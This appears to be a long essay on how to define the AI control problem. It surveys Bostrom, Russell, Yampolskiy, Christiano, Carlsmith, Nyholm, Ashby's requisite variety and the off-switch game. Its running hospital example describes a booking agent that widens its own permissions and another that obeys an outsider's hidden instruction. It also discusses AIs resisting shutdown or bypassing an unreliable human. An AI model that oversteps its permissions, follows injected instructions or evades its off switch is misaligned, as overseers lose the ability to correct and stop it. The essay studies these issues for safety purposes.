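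The choice of who should be in control has political consequences. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reprints a definition by the researcher Daniel Dewey, who describes the problem as understanding and managing the risks from superintelligent systems that nobody has purposefully built to respect our values. Dewey treats oppressive governments that use such systems for violence as a fairly separate problem. On this view, a dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence may have no control problem. Yampolskiy's statement doesn't allow this, because it requires humanity to be safely in control.

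Humanity has no agreed way of giving a machine instructions. A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* complained that people discussing the problem kept writing "we" and "us", when politics always includes a "them". Russell doesn't claim to have settled how a machine should weigh one person's preferences against another's, or what it should do about people whose preferences are evil. Preferences also change, so he asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. Worse, the machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Under a definition based only on whether people get what they want, those people would still be in control.

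If the control problem is defined without reference to benefit, it has a trivial solution, because a machine that nobody ever switches on is strictly under human control. Few people would accept that solution, given what they stand to gain from AI. Russell estimates that raising everyone in the world to a respectable standard of living, which general-purpose AI might make possible, would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today. Agar argues that fear of very improbable disasters shouldn't delay such benefits. Russell answers this kind of objection with the example of nuclear power, which in his view has largely failed to deliver its benefits because people paid too little attention to containment. If he is right, including benefit in the definition doesn't necessarily support developing AI faster.

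If we apply these statements of the control problem to the hospital's booking agent, which is far from superintelligent, it can pass under one and fail under another. Suppose that after version (c) the IT staff move the permissions file out of the agent's reach and require a human signature for every change, and these barriers hold. The hospital has then succeeded by Bostrom's standard, through capability control, even if the agent would still change its permissions if it could.

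The hospital has failed by Russell's standard, because the barriers hold only while the agent isn't clever enough to get past them. He points out that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure even against ordinary humans. Whether it has failed by Yampolskiy's standard depends on how long approvals take. If each repair waits three weeks for a signature while patients are still being double-booked, the hospital is in control but gets little benefit from the agent.

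### From control to alignment

During the 2010s, many researchers began to talk about the alignment problem instead of the control problem. One of them was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. He defines the alignment problem as the problem of building powerful AI systems aligned with their operators.

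This definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano calls this AI aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. An aligned AI can also overlook a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

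By this test, the booking agent in version (a) may be aligned but mistaken. It does less well by Russell's approach, under which it should have been unsure whether the staff member also meant future appointments and had good reason to ask. Christiano also expects an aligned AI to consider asking, but by his definition an AI that misjudges when to ask is still aligned. The choice of definition therefore affects whether the hospital should look for the fault in the agent's motives or its judgement.

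Christiano had earlier called his subject part of the "control problem", following Bostrom, but changed the name to "alignment" after some people expressed concern about the phrase. The new name is also narrower. He describes the control problem as coping with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment is one way to do this, by making sure they don't differ, and it excludes methods such as locking the AI in a very secure box. In 2018 he saw a tentative consensus in favour of alignment.

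In Bostrom's terms, "alignment" retains motivation selection but omits capability control. That makes it too narrow to name the whole problem, because someone who asks only how to align an AI hasn't asked what happens if the attempt fails.

Not everyone has used the word this narrowly. Yampolskiy's list includes a much broader aim, "an AI that produces good outcomes when you run it", which would cover nearly everything that could go wrong. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for an AI that is trying to do what people want.

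Critics of the narrow definition object that it classes some of the hardest problems as mere problems of competence. An AI might sincerely try to help people and still corrupt their judgement, for instance by inventing entertainments they can't resist. Christiano accepts that a broader definition is defensible, but thinks many of the problems it would add are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

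The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, uses "alignment problem" for something close to the old control problem. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) builds the definition from two goals: Safety, which means avoiding a loss of control, and Benefits, which means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. The core difficulty is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety. Yampolskiy's statement contains much the same pair of goals. Carlsmith deliberately leaves open what part an AI's motives should play, so his alignment problem also covers capability control (limits on what the AI can do), as the old control problem did.

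Carlsmith mentions a suggestion that "control" might be a better word than "safety" for the first goal, but notes that "control" has implications of its own. Since 2023, "AI control" has also referred more narrowly to safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its developers.

Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of not failing. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and in early 2025 he wrote that they were still doing so. They *handle* it if they build such agents without losing control but can't safely get the main benefits from them, perhaps because the agents can be trusted only with mathematics. They *solve* it if they can safely use the agents' main abilities. People who avoid or handle the problem might still get most of the benefits by other means, such as AI systems that aren't agents or improvements to human thinking. Under Russell's statement,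 it isn't obvious whether deciding never to build the machines would solve the problem or avoid it.

Carlsmith also asks for less than Russell does. He doesn't require safety at all scales, which is close to Russell's "arbitrarily high" intelligence, or permanent safety, which is close to Russell's "forever". He argues that people should aim to get safe help from the first superintelligent systems and use it to decide whether and how to go further, rather than try to work out now how to control the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. In his view, if those systems can't find a safe way to continue, people wouldn't have found one either.

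This is a little like I. J. Good's hope for a machine docile enough to tell us how to control it, except that Carlsmith counts getting the machine's help safely as part of the problem. He admits that, by this lower standard, one developer could solve the problem while somebody else's AI was already out of control.

Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or trying to escape. He defines a loss of control as such AIs becoming the dominant actors on the planet. If people freely hand the running of their civilisation to AIs that never go rogue, they haven't lost control in this sense, though Carlsmith says the result could still be bad. Yampolskiy would say that people had given up control, since the AIs would be making the decisions. Anyone who thinks people shouldn't be free to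 hand over power in this way will need Yampolskiy's statement or a separate rule.

Carlsmith assumes only that it is better, on the whole, for people to know how to prevent rogue behaviour, not that human control over AI is always good. If AI systems are moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, some ways of confining and altering them might be seriously unjust. Defining the control problem doesn't require deciding when people should use their knowledge of how to prevent rogue behaviour.

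### Whether people ever had control

People can remain in control only if they have it now. Edward A. Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, denies that they do. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2022), he answers the title question with a no, because "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He asks who "we" are, and calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd".

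Lee, who has written software for forty years, rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology results from deliberate design. He thinks technology evolves and engineers mostly supply the mutations. Their programming languages, tools and existing code shape a product more than their decisions do, and the culture around it then determines whether it spreads. Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who observed that fishermen in Brittany copy every boat from another boat. Bad boats sink and nobody copies them, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may likewise have shaped Facebook more than its engineers have.

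Farming is a better example, because it changed nearly everyone's life. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how it spread through competition. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over land. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, and most people probably wouldn't have chosen this. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

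Lee and Assadi give good reasons to doubt that humanity has ever controlled the course of its history. Individual people and organizations can still have control to lose. Nobody decided that farming should spread, but any farmer could stop ploughing. Likewise, the hospital has no say in how AI agents develop, but it can switch off its own agent today and could lose the ability to do so. Lee's objection barely applies to Bostrom's statement, which is about a particular machine and the people who build it. It is a stronger objection to Yampolskiy's statement, which depends on humanity being in control.

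Lee's conclusion also relies on a strict idea of control. He ends by saying that people can still nudge technology, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. Most people would say that someone who can redirect a supertanker has some control over it. In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) asks to what extent humans control technology, which leaves room for a partial answer. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), he wrote that his argument would not reassure people who fear losing control of AI.

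Chin and colleagues mention Lee's objection, and their definition of control as setting and achieving goals offers an answer. People who can get food, find shelter and see their friends have a good deal of control in this sense, even if nobody steers civilisation as a whole. An AI could take much of that control away by causing enough disruption, without gaining control of anything itself. However, Chin and colleagues accept that by their definition people could lose control long before AI existed. Anyone who wants a definition that identifies a new danger from AI will have to add to theirs.

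Assadi replies instead that humanity may gain control it never had. People in the Stone Age couldn't have coordinated across the world. A future world government could ban practices that competition would otherwise force on everyone. Very strong cooperation between states might have the same effect, and so might technology that made defence much easier than attack. AI could help, since machines with stable goals might carry out a decision indefinitely. On this view, people stand to lose their first real opportunity to choose. But Assadi would count it as humanity's choice if "some group of humans" once decided the machines' goals. Everyone else would have to live with that group's decision, so Lee is right to ask who "we" are.

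Carlsmith's definition avoids most of the difficulty because it doesn't require that anyone was directing humanity's future. He points out that no single group rules the world, and that humans became the dominant species without any group planning it. Rogue AI systems could displace humans in the same uncoordinated way. Gorillas never chose their own future either, but they still lost something when their survival came to depend on humans.

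## Specifying what it takes to be in control

*On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Whether the passenger is in control depends on what the car does next and on what the passenger meant.

Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger needn't say anything, and the car drives to the gym because it believes a workout would do the passenger good.

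Each step replaces some literal obedience with the machine's judgement, and the judgement has to be better each time. To stop immediately, the car only needs to understand the words. To find a safe place it has to know about roads, to choose the rest stop it needs a fairly good idea of what this passenger wants, and to choose the gym it needs a view about what is good for people. Wrong guesses can also do more harm. A passenger who asked to stop after smelling smoke would much rather be on the hard shoulder than still ten minutes from a rest stop.

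These types describe only the car's first response. If the passenger answers "No, now", an aligned car leaves the passenger in control only if it then pulls over. A definition based on the four types should therefore also specify how the system responds when somebody repeats or withdraws an order. Formal conditions for obeying shutdown are attempts to specify this.

Implicit control seems to provide a good deal of both control and safety, since the car stops and nobody runs into it. Yampolskiy argues that people can't have both. He would presumably reply that this is enough for a car but not for a superintelligence, because he thinks "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake.

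### What a person can do to a machine

Somebody who turns the steering wheel has direct control of a car, whereas a passenger who tells a chauffeur to drive to the station has what Nyholm calls indirect control. People control their moods indirectly too. Nobody can simply decide to be cheerful, but a run in the forest or a cup of hot chocolate may help.

Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in bad weather or when tired, while a poor driver may manage only when rested and on a dry road. Nyholm suspects that control over AI systems will often be like the poor driver's, good enough in the laboratory but unreliable outside it.

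He then divides control into five aspects, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. The thing tracks the person's values, wishes or instructions.
2. The person understands it.
3. The person can monitor it.
4. The person can intervene, and can do so precisely, often and easily.
5. The person can change it, update it or stop it.

Someone who had all five aspects fully and in all circumstances would have as much control as possible. Nyholm thinks that different people usually hold different aspects, and this is likely in the hospital. The company that built the booking agent understands it best, the IT staff can stop it, and the receptionists are the first to notice something odd in Monday's appointments. If these people seldom talk to one another, the hospital may have very little actual control even if someone there or at the company holds each aspect.

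A person can also have one aspect of control without another that it depends on. Nyholm mentions a 2018 accident in which an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver on board. The driver had the power to stop the car, but using it depended on watching what the car was doing, and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

Tracking differs from the other four aspects in this list, which are about what a person knows or can do. A machine could track somebody's wishes perfectly because it happened to be benevolent, even if nobody could influence it. People would then have some control over it by Nyholm's account, but none by the rougher definition used so far, which is the ability to direct, correct and stop a system. Anyone who adopts the list should decide whether tracking alone is ever enough for control.

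### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues propose that people are in control if they can set goals that they could plausibly attain, and then reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Someone who plans to win the lottery isn't in control either, even if they win. This definition fits the attitude of many passengers, who don't care who is driving as long as they catch their flight.

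Chin and colleagues considered definitions from engineering but found them too narrow. A schoolteacher can be in control of a class, and a party can be in control of a government, without anything like the valves and levers of a chemical plant. They name four requirements to cover such cases.

To be in control, people must be able to set goals and replace the ones that fail. They need a working control loop, which means repeatedly sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. A thermostat does this with a thermometer, a rule and a heater. They also need requisite variety, which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. If they rely on other people or machines, those helpers' goals must be sufficiently aligned with their own.

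Chin and colleagues' main example is a delivery company that chooses routes, sets deadlines and pays bonuses, but leaves the driving to its drivers. A driver who wants to learn the guitar doesn't threaten the company's control as long as he practises at home, but one who leaves parcels in a hedge so he can finish early does. The company can be in control of its deliveries while having little direct control over any driver, and Chin and colleagues think that humanity might likewise keep control of what it cares about without having direct control over AI systems.

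Conversely, if people flood the courts with fake evidence made by AI, judges may lose the ability to settle cases properly, even if every AI system involved does as it is told. Most definitions of loss of control would not cover this case because they are only about whether people can still constrain the AI.

The weak point in Chin and colleagues' account is that it lets people replace their goals. They imagine a job applicant who gives up after many rejections and decides to claim unemployment benefit instead. They reasonably treat this flexibility as part of being in control, since a person who could never abandon a hopeless goal would be stuck. But a hospital that loses Monday's clinic could also decide to aim only to apologise to every patient by Tuesday, and reliably achieve that. Chin and colleagues leave it to the people who set a goal, and to the context, to decide what counts as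 plausible and reliable. For a contract or a law, somebody should fix a few goals in advance, such as that no patient loses an appointment, so that people can't count as in control just because they lowered their goals.

### Requisite variety

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he explains it with a game for two players. D, for disturbance, picks a row of the table below. R, for regulator, sees D's choice and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wants an *a*.

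| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could force a *b* or a *c* just as easily, so Ashby says that R has complete control of the outcome. This depends on R seeing D's move first. Every column contains all three letters, so if R had to choose first, R couldn't guarantee any particular outcome. Norbert Wiener's argument for counting oversight as part of control applies even to this small game.

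Now suppose the table has 12 rows and only 4 columns, and that no letter appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances never has the same outcome. With only 4 responses to 12 disturbances, R must use at least one response for three or more of them, and each of those will have a different outcome. However well R plays, there will be at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, R would need 12 responses.

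*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, gives the general rule as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances, V(R) the variety of responses, and K buffering, meaning anything that weakens disturbances before anyone has to respond. The formula uses subtraction instead of division because it expresses variety in logarithms. For example, 12 disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 bits (logarithms to base 2) and 4 responses have a variety of 2 bits. With no buffering, the difference is 1.58 bits, which corresponds to 3 outcomes.

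Suppose the hospital's booking agent can go wrong in 12 ways and the IT staff have 4 responses, such as rejecting a change or restoring a backup. A normal Monday clinic can appear at most once in each column, so the staff can fix at most 4 of the 12 problems. If the problems arise by chance and are equally common, the staff can fix at most a third of those that occur. An attacker who knows the table will always choose a problem the staff can't fix. The same law applies in both cases, but the hospital fares much worse against the attacker.

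The law's assumption does not hold for an off switch. Switching the agent off has much the same result whatever the agent was doing wrong, so this single response can deal with all 12 problems. But it also leaves the hospital without a booking agent. A reliable off switch can therefore give people a great deal of control over a machine but rather little over the work it was doing for them.

The hospital can improve the odds in two other ways: by moving the permissions file out of the agent's reach, or by having staff check each change. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* contrasts a tortoise, whose shell makes all sorts of bites and blows almost harmless, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch and parry every thrust. Moving the file protects the hospital as a shell would, while staff who check changes are like the fencer and need skill, information and time. Their job gets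 harder as agents become able to do more things, and to do them faster, and at some point they will need machines to help them.

However, shells can also keep an agent from doing its job. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will actually do. A powerful heater set never to run at full power has less effective variety than its size suggests, and may leave the room cold in a blizzard. Restrictions that keep an agent from misbehaving usually reduce its effective variety too. The hospital's agent can't fix the double-booking without changing the rota, so a ban on changing the rota keeps the agent within its permissions but leaves the patients double-booked. Chin and colleagues mention a "control paradox", described by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in which more control in some areas tends to mean less in others.

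The law also suggests that good regulation can be slightly dangerous, because it hides disturbances from anyone who sees only the outcome. Ashby imagines choosing between two water baths by looking at a day's temperature record for each. He can learn nothing from the better bath's record about the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it. Similarly, if a booking agent copes well, patients won't see the difficulties it dealt with, and neither will a manager who looks only at whether clinics run on time. To monitor such an agent, staff have to look at what it did as well as at the results.

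All these numbers depend on how people count. Thousands of misspelt names could be counted as thousands of disturbances or as one. The law is therefore more useful for spotting a shortage of responses than for certifying that a hospital has enough.

### Scoring the hospital's agent

The table applies the three accounts to the three versions of the hospital example. In (a) the agent takes a request too literally, in (b) it obeys an outsider's hidden instruction, and in (c) it widens its own permissions to fix the double-booking.

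| | Yampolskiy | Nyholm | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Explicit control, and it worked | The agent did not track what the staff member meant; staff can still stop it | The hospital lost control of the goal of running the clinic |
| (b) | Explicit control, by a stranger | Tracking was not robust, because it failed against a trick | The same loss, caused by a loop that took a false request for a real one |
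| (c) | Aligned on the fault, delegated on the permissions | The agent tracked the wish but not the instruction; intervening became harder, though staff can still stop it | The hospital kept control of the goal of ending double-booking and lost control of the goal of limiting the agent |

The accounts disagree most about version (a). The agent did exactly what the request said, so anyone who equates control with obedience must count this as a success, even though three hundred patients were left without appointments. Version (b) shows a gap in Yampolskiy's four types of control, which don't take into account who gave the order. He addresses this elsewhere in the paper, writing that if "a random user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it".

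Version (c) is harder to judge. Someone who cares mainly about results will think the hospital did well, since the patients are better off and the agent understood what the staff wanted. On Nyholm's list the same event looks worrying, because the agent removed one of the staff's ways to intervene, and they may not know it did. Chin and colleagues can accommodate both reactions, because they allow people to be in control of one goal and not of another, but the hospital still has to decide which goal matters more. A further question is how serious the loss has to be before anyone calls it loss of control.

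Nyholm's list is probably the most useful of the three for everyday supervision, since an auditor can check each aspect separately. But the auditor could not use it to determine whether Monday's clinic will run. For that, the hospital needs goals of the kind Chin and colleagues have in mind.

### Meaningful human control

People who worry about autonomous weapons faced the same difficulty earlier. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and diplomats at the United Nations soon took up the phrase. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only. Article 36 argued that a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer tells him to, without knowing what he is firing at, isn't really in control of the attack, even though the weapon fires only when he presses the button.

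The phrase won wide support partly because it leaves open how much control is enough. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it more exactly with two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. The second is that it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands it and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

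Nyholm's list includes tracking but nothing quite like tracing, although he discusses the worry that nobody may be responsible for what an autonomous system does. Tracing would be a valuable addition in a hospital. In version (c), it isn't obvious who is responsible for the change to the rota, because the person who asked for the repair didn't know about the change and the person who wrote the permissions had forbidden it.

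*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* applies the phrase to superintelligence and gives it five requirements. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This list resembles Nyholm's but leaves out tracking, so a benevolent machine that nobody could influence would fail completely. The paper argues that such control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, partly because people would be competing with something faster and more strategic than they are.

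That conclusion depends a good deal on treating the properties as requirements, whereas Nyholm treats his as matters of degree. Nobody fully understands the neural networks inside today's agents, so under a strict reading of the five requirements, the hospital already lacks meaningful control of its booking agent, however good its off switch is. A regulator could apply the requirements strictly to weapons and more loosely to appointments, but it would have to say so.

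### Whether more control is better

Nyholm thinks the value of control depends on who is controlling whom or what. Self-control is good, and many philosophers consider it good in itself. Control over another adult is usually bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case. People can want too much control even over harmless things, which is why we call some of them control freaks.

Control over an AI system might resemble either self-control or control over someone else. Nyholm suggests that when people use AI to pursue their own goals, it can be an extension of their agency, and keeping it under control is then a form of self-control. He applies this to groups too, such as hospital staff. By this reasoning, version (c) is a lapse in the hospital's self-control, a little like that of a drunk driver who loses control of a car.

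Control over a humanlike robot looks more like control over somebody else. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, so he objects to what such control would symbolise, not to any wrong done to the robot. But leaving the robot uncontrolled might be unsafe. He calls this a control dilemma. His "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good. He advises avoiding humanoid robots unless there is a very strong reason to build them, or at least controlling them in a way that shows some distaste for doing so.

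The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody should want complete control. A person who decided every detail of what an AI system did, including when and how, would lose most of the benefit of having one. Even a jealous husband who wants to choose his wife's friends does not want to decide how often she blinks. People want considerable control, which Vacek argues is often acceptable even over another person. Managers have it over their staff, and teachers over their pupils, within limits that depend on the role. For example, a manager may check an employee's work but should not interfere with her religion.

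Vacek's reply seems right about ordinary roles, and it weakens the dilemma. But it doesn't remove the dilemma, because employees agree to their jobs and can leave them, and a robot can do neither. We would still need to know whether controlling a humanoid robot is more like managing an employee or dominating a spouse. This question hardly applies to the booking agent, which doesn't resemble a person.

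Arvan, in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), takes more seriously the possibility that AIs could have minds. He considers three ways to build an AI that acts morally and argues that each creates different problems. An AI that applies moral rules without understanding them as people do is likely to behave inhumanely. One that understands them somewhat as we do, but with our errors corrected, may magnify the errors that remain. One with a moral psychology like ours would probably share our failings. It would also plausibly be conscious, with interests and a will of its own, so it should have rights and freedoms similar to ours.

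Arvan also uses "New Control Problem", but for the problem of making sure that people and humanlike AIs exert a morally appropriate amount of control over *each other*. He thinks solving it would at least require what Hume and Rawls called the circumstances of justice, which include a rough equality of power. He doubts we could create these circumstances between people and far more capable machines.

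The part about humanlike AIs depends on the claim, which Nyholm would reject, that an AI with a humanlike moral psychology would probably be conscious. Even so, Arvan raises the possibility, missing from most definitions of control, that an AI system might have a legitimate claim to some control over people. Anyone who doesn't find this absurd should avoid defining control as something that only humans may have.

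### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about delegated control, though they didn't use the term. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

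Supporters of letting AI decide argue that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers.

Critics told Axios that this would put people on a slippery slope to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

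Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He thought AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said he had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports him saying that more autonomy there was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. But he thought some uses might need to slow or stop, to protect jobs or to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI by itself. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

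Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed. Castro suggests the executives may be closer in practice than they sound. Their stated positions on governance are indeed nearly identical.

Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to classify. Mills quotes him as saying that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, but that in many other cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Distributing a society's resources is surely governance, but he offered this as one possibility and added that the AI's choices could derive from human values, so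 the essay isn't good evidence that he favours such an economy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his November post didn't address these remarks.

Yampolskiy's types of control help show where the comparison with cars fails. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, so the car is under implicit or aligned control. The car's safety record is a good reason to let it choose when to brake. Handing over authority would be much more like letting it decide that the passenger should go to the gym, and the safety record is no reason to do that.

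The case for a handover also assumes that control is valuable only for the results it brings. Amodei rejected this when he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Nyholm would agree that people often value control for its own sake. If they are right, someone could accept that AI would govern better and still reasonably refuse to let it govern.

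Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that many people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), the Harvard Crimson's article on a lecture he gave, quotes him as saying that they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not a belief that it is good. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on the lecture, Ball (2026) says these views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

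The distinction between delegating tasks and delegating governance may fail in practice, because people can hand over governance one task at a time without deciding to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then keep every legal power to intervene but not know when to use it. A hospital that lets its agent manage bookings, then the rota, then the waiting list has delegated only tasks, but the agent may end up deciding which patients the hospital treats first.

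## Writing the definition as mathematics

The accounts of control so far leave much to judgement. Two sensible people could go through Nyholm's five aspects, disagree about whether the hospital controls its booking agent, and have no way to settle it. A mathematical definition helps because anyone who accepts it also has to accept whatever follows from it. It also makes the assumptions easier for critics to find. But a proof applies only to the model, which leaves out much of the real hospital.

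### Gans's three conditions

The economist Joshua Gans borrows a model of a "jungle" economy, in which nobody trades and a stronger agent can simply take what a weaker one owns. In this jungle somebody is deciding whether to switch on an AI. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, says that this owner has a control problem if three conditions all hold:

1. The owner and the AI have different interests.
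2. The AI's ideal amount of resources is more than the owner, and everyone no stronger than the owner, holds in total.
3. The AI is stronger than the owner.

An owner who switches on such an AI loses everything. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which can always make more of them with more metal.

If the first condition fails, the AI uses the resources as the owner would have. If the second fails, the AI may take some of the resources, but it has enough before it has taken them all. If the third fails, the AI would like to take the resources but can't. Bostrom's motivation selection aims to make the first condition fail, and his capability control aims to make the third fail. Building an AI with modest wants could make the second fail, but this is harder than it sounds. Gans repeats Bostrom's warning that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips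 might use up any amount of resources checking its count.

In version (c) of the hospital example, the staff could still switch the booking agent off, so the third condition fails and the hospital has no control problem by this definition. The definition suits someone worried about an AI taking everything, but it is too coarse for running a clinic.

The model also assumes that no one loses anything by using power and that the weak can't band together. The second assumption matters a lot because people usually control things stronger than any one of them by banding together. Without that assumption, the third condition would have to compare the AI with everyone willing to help the owner.

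Gans finds that an AI can have a control problem too. Suppose the paperclip AI can become more powerful only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would be stronger, have different goals and take the first one's resources, so the paperclip AI leaves it off. Gans concludes that such AIs might regulate themselves. He acknowledges that this depends on the need for a separate AI. The danger returns if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals, and he doesn't claim to know whether an AI can do this.

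### The off-switch game

Other researchers have asked what happens if there is no conflict of interests from the start. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims only to do what is good for a particular human, but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering one action. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The human knows what the action is worth to her.

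Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the robot can't tell which. Its three choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for a human who never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the robot waits, and gains 4 because in 40 per cent of cases the human stops an action worth −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting for a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

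Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5 and the robot still waits. If she errs half the time, waiting is worth 1, and a robot that maximizes only her welfare will bypass her.

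The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot is wrong if it acts. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, the robot defers only to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it would make alone. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good defers only to a human who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by waiting. If it knows the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10 × (1 − *e*). If it knows the action is worth −10, switching off gives 0 and waiting gives −10*e*. Waiting is only as good as the alternative if the human never errs (*e* = 0), and is worse if there is any chance that she will. This makes precise a point in Russell's approach, that a machine's reason to accept the off switch comes from its uncertainty.

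Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Most parents would agree, but this means the toddler isn't in control of the car. The robot in this game tries to serve a person well and leaves that person in control only as a means to that end, so it stops deferring when the person becomes too unreliable.

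Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations with a population of customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. More uncertainty made it readier to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The example of the coin-tossing human shows that uncertainty isn't always enough.

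The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether it has old or new deletion code, but she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

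| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

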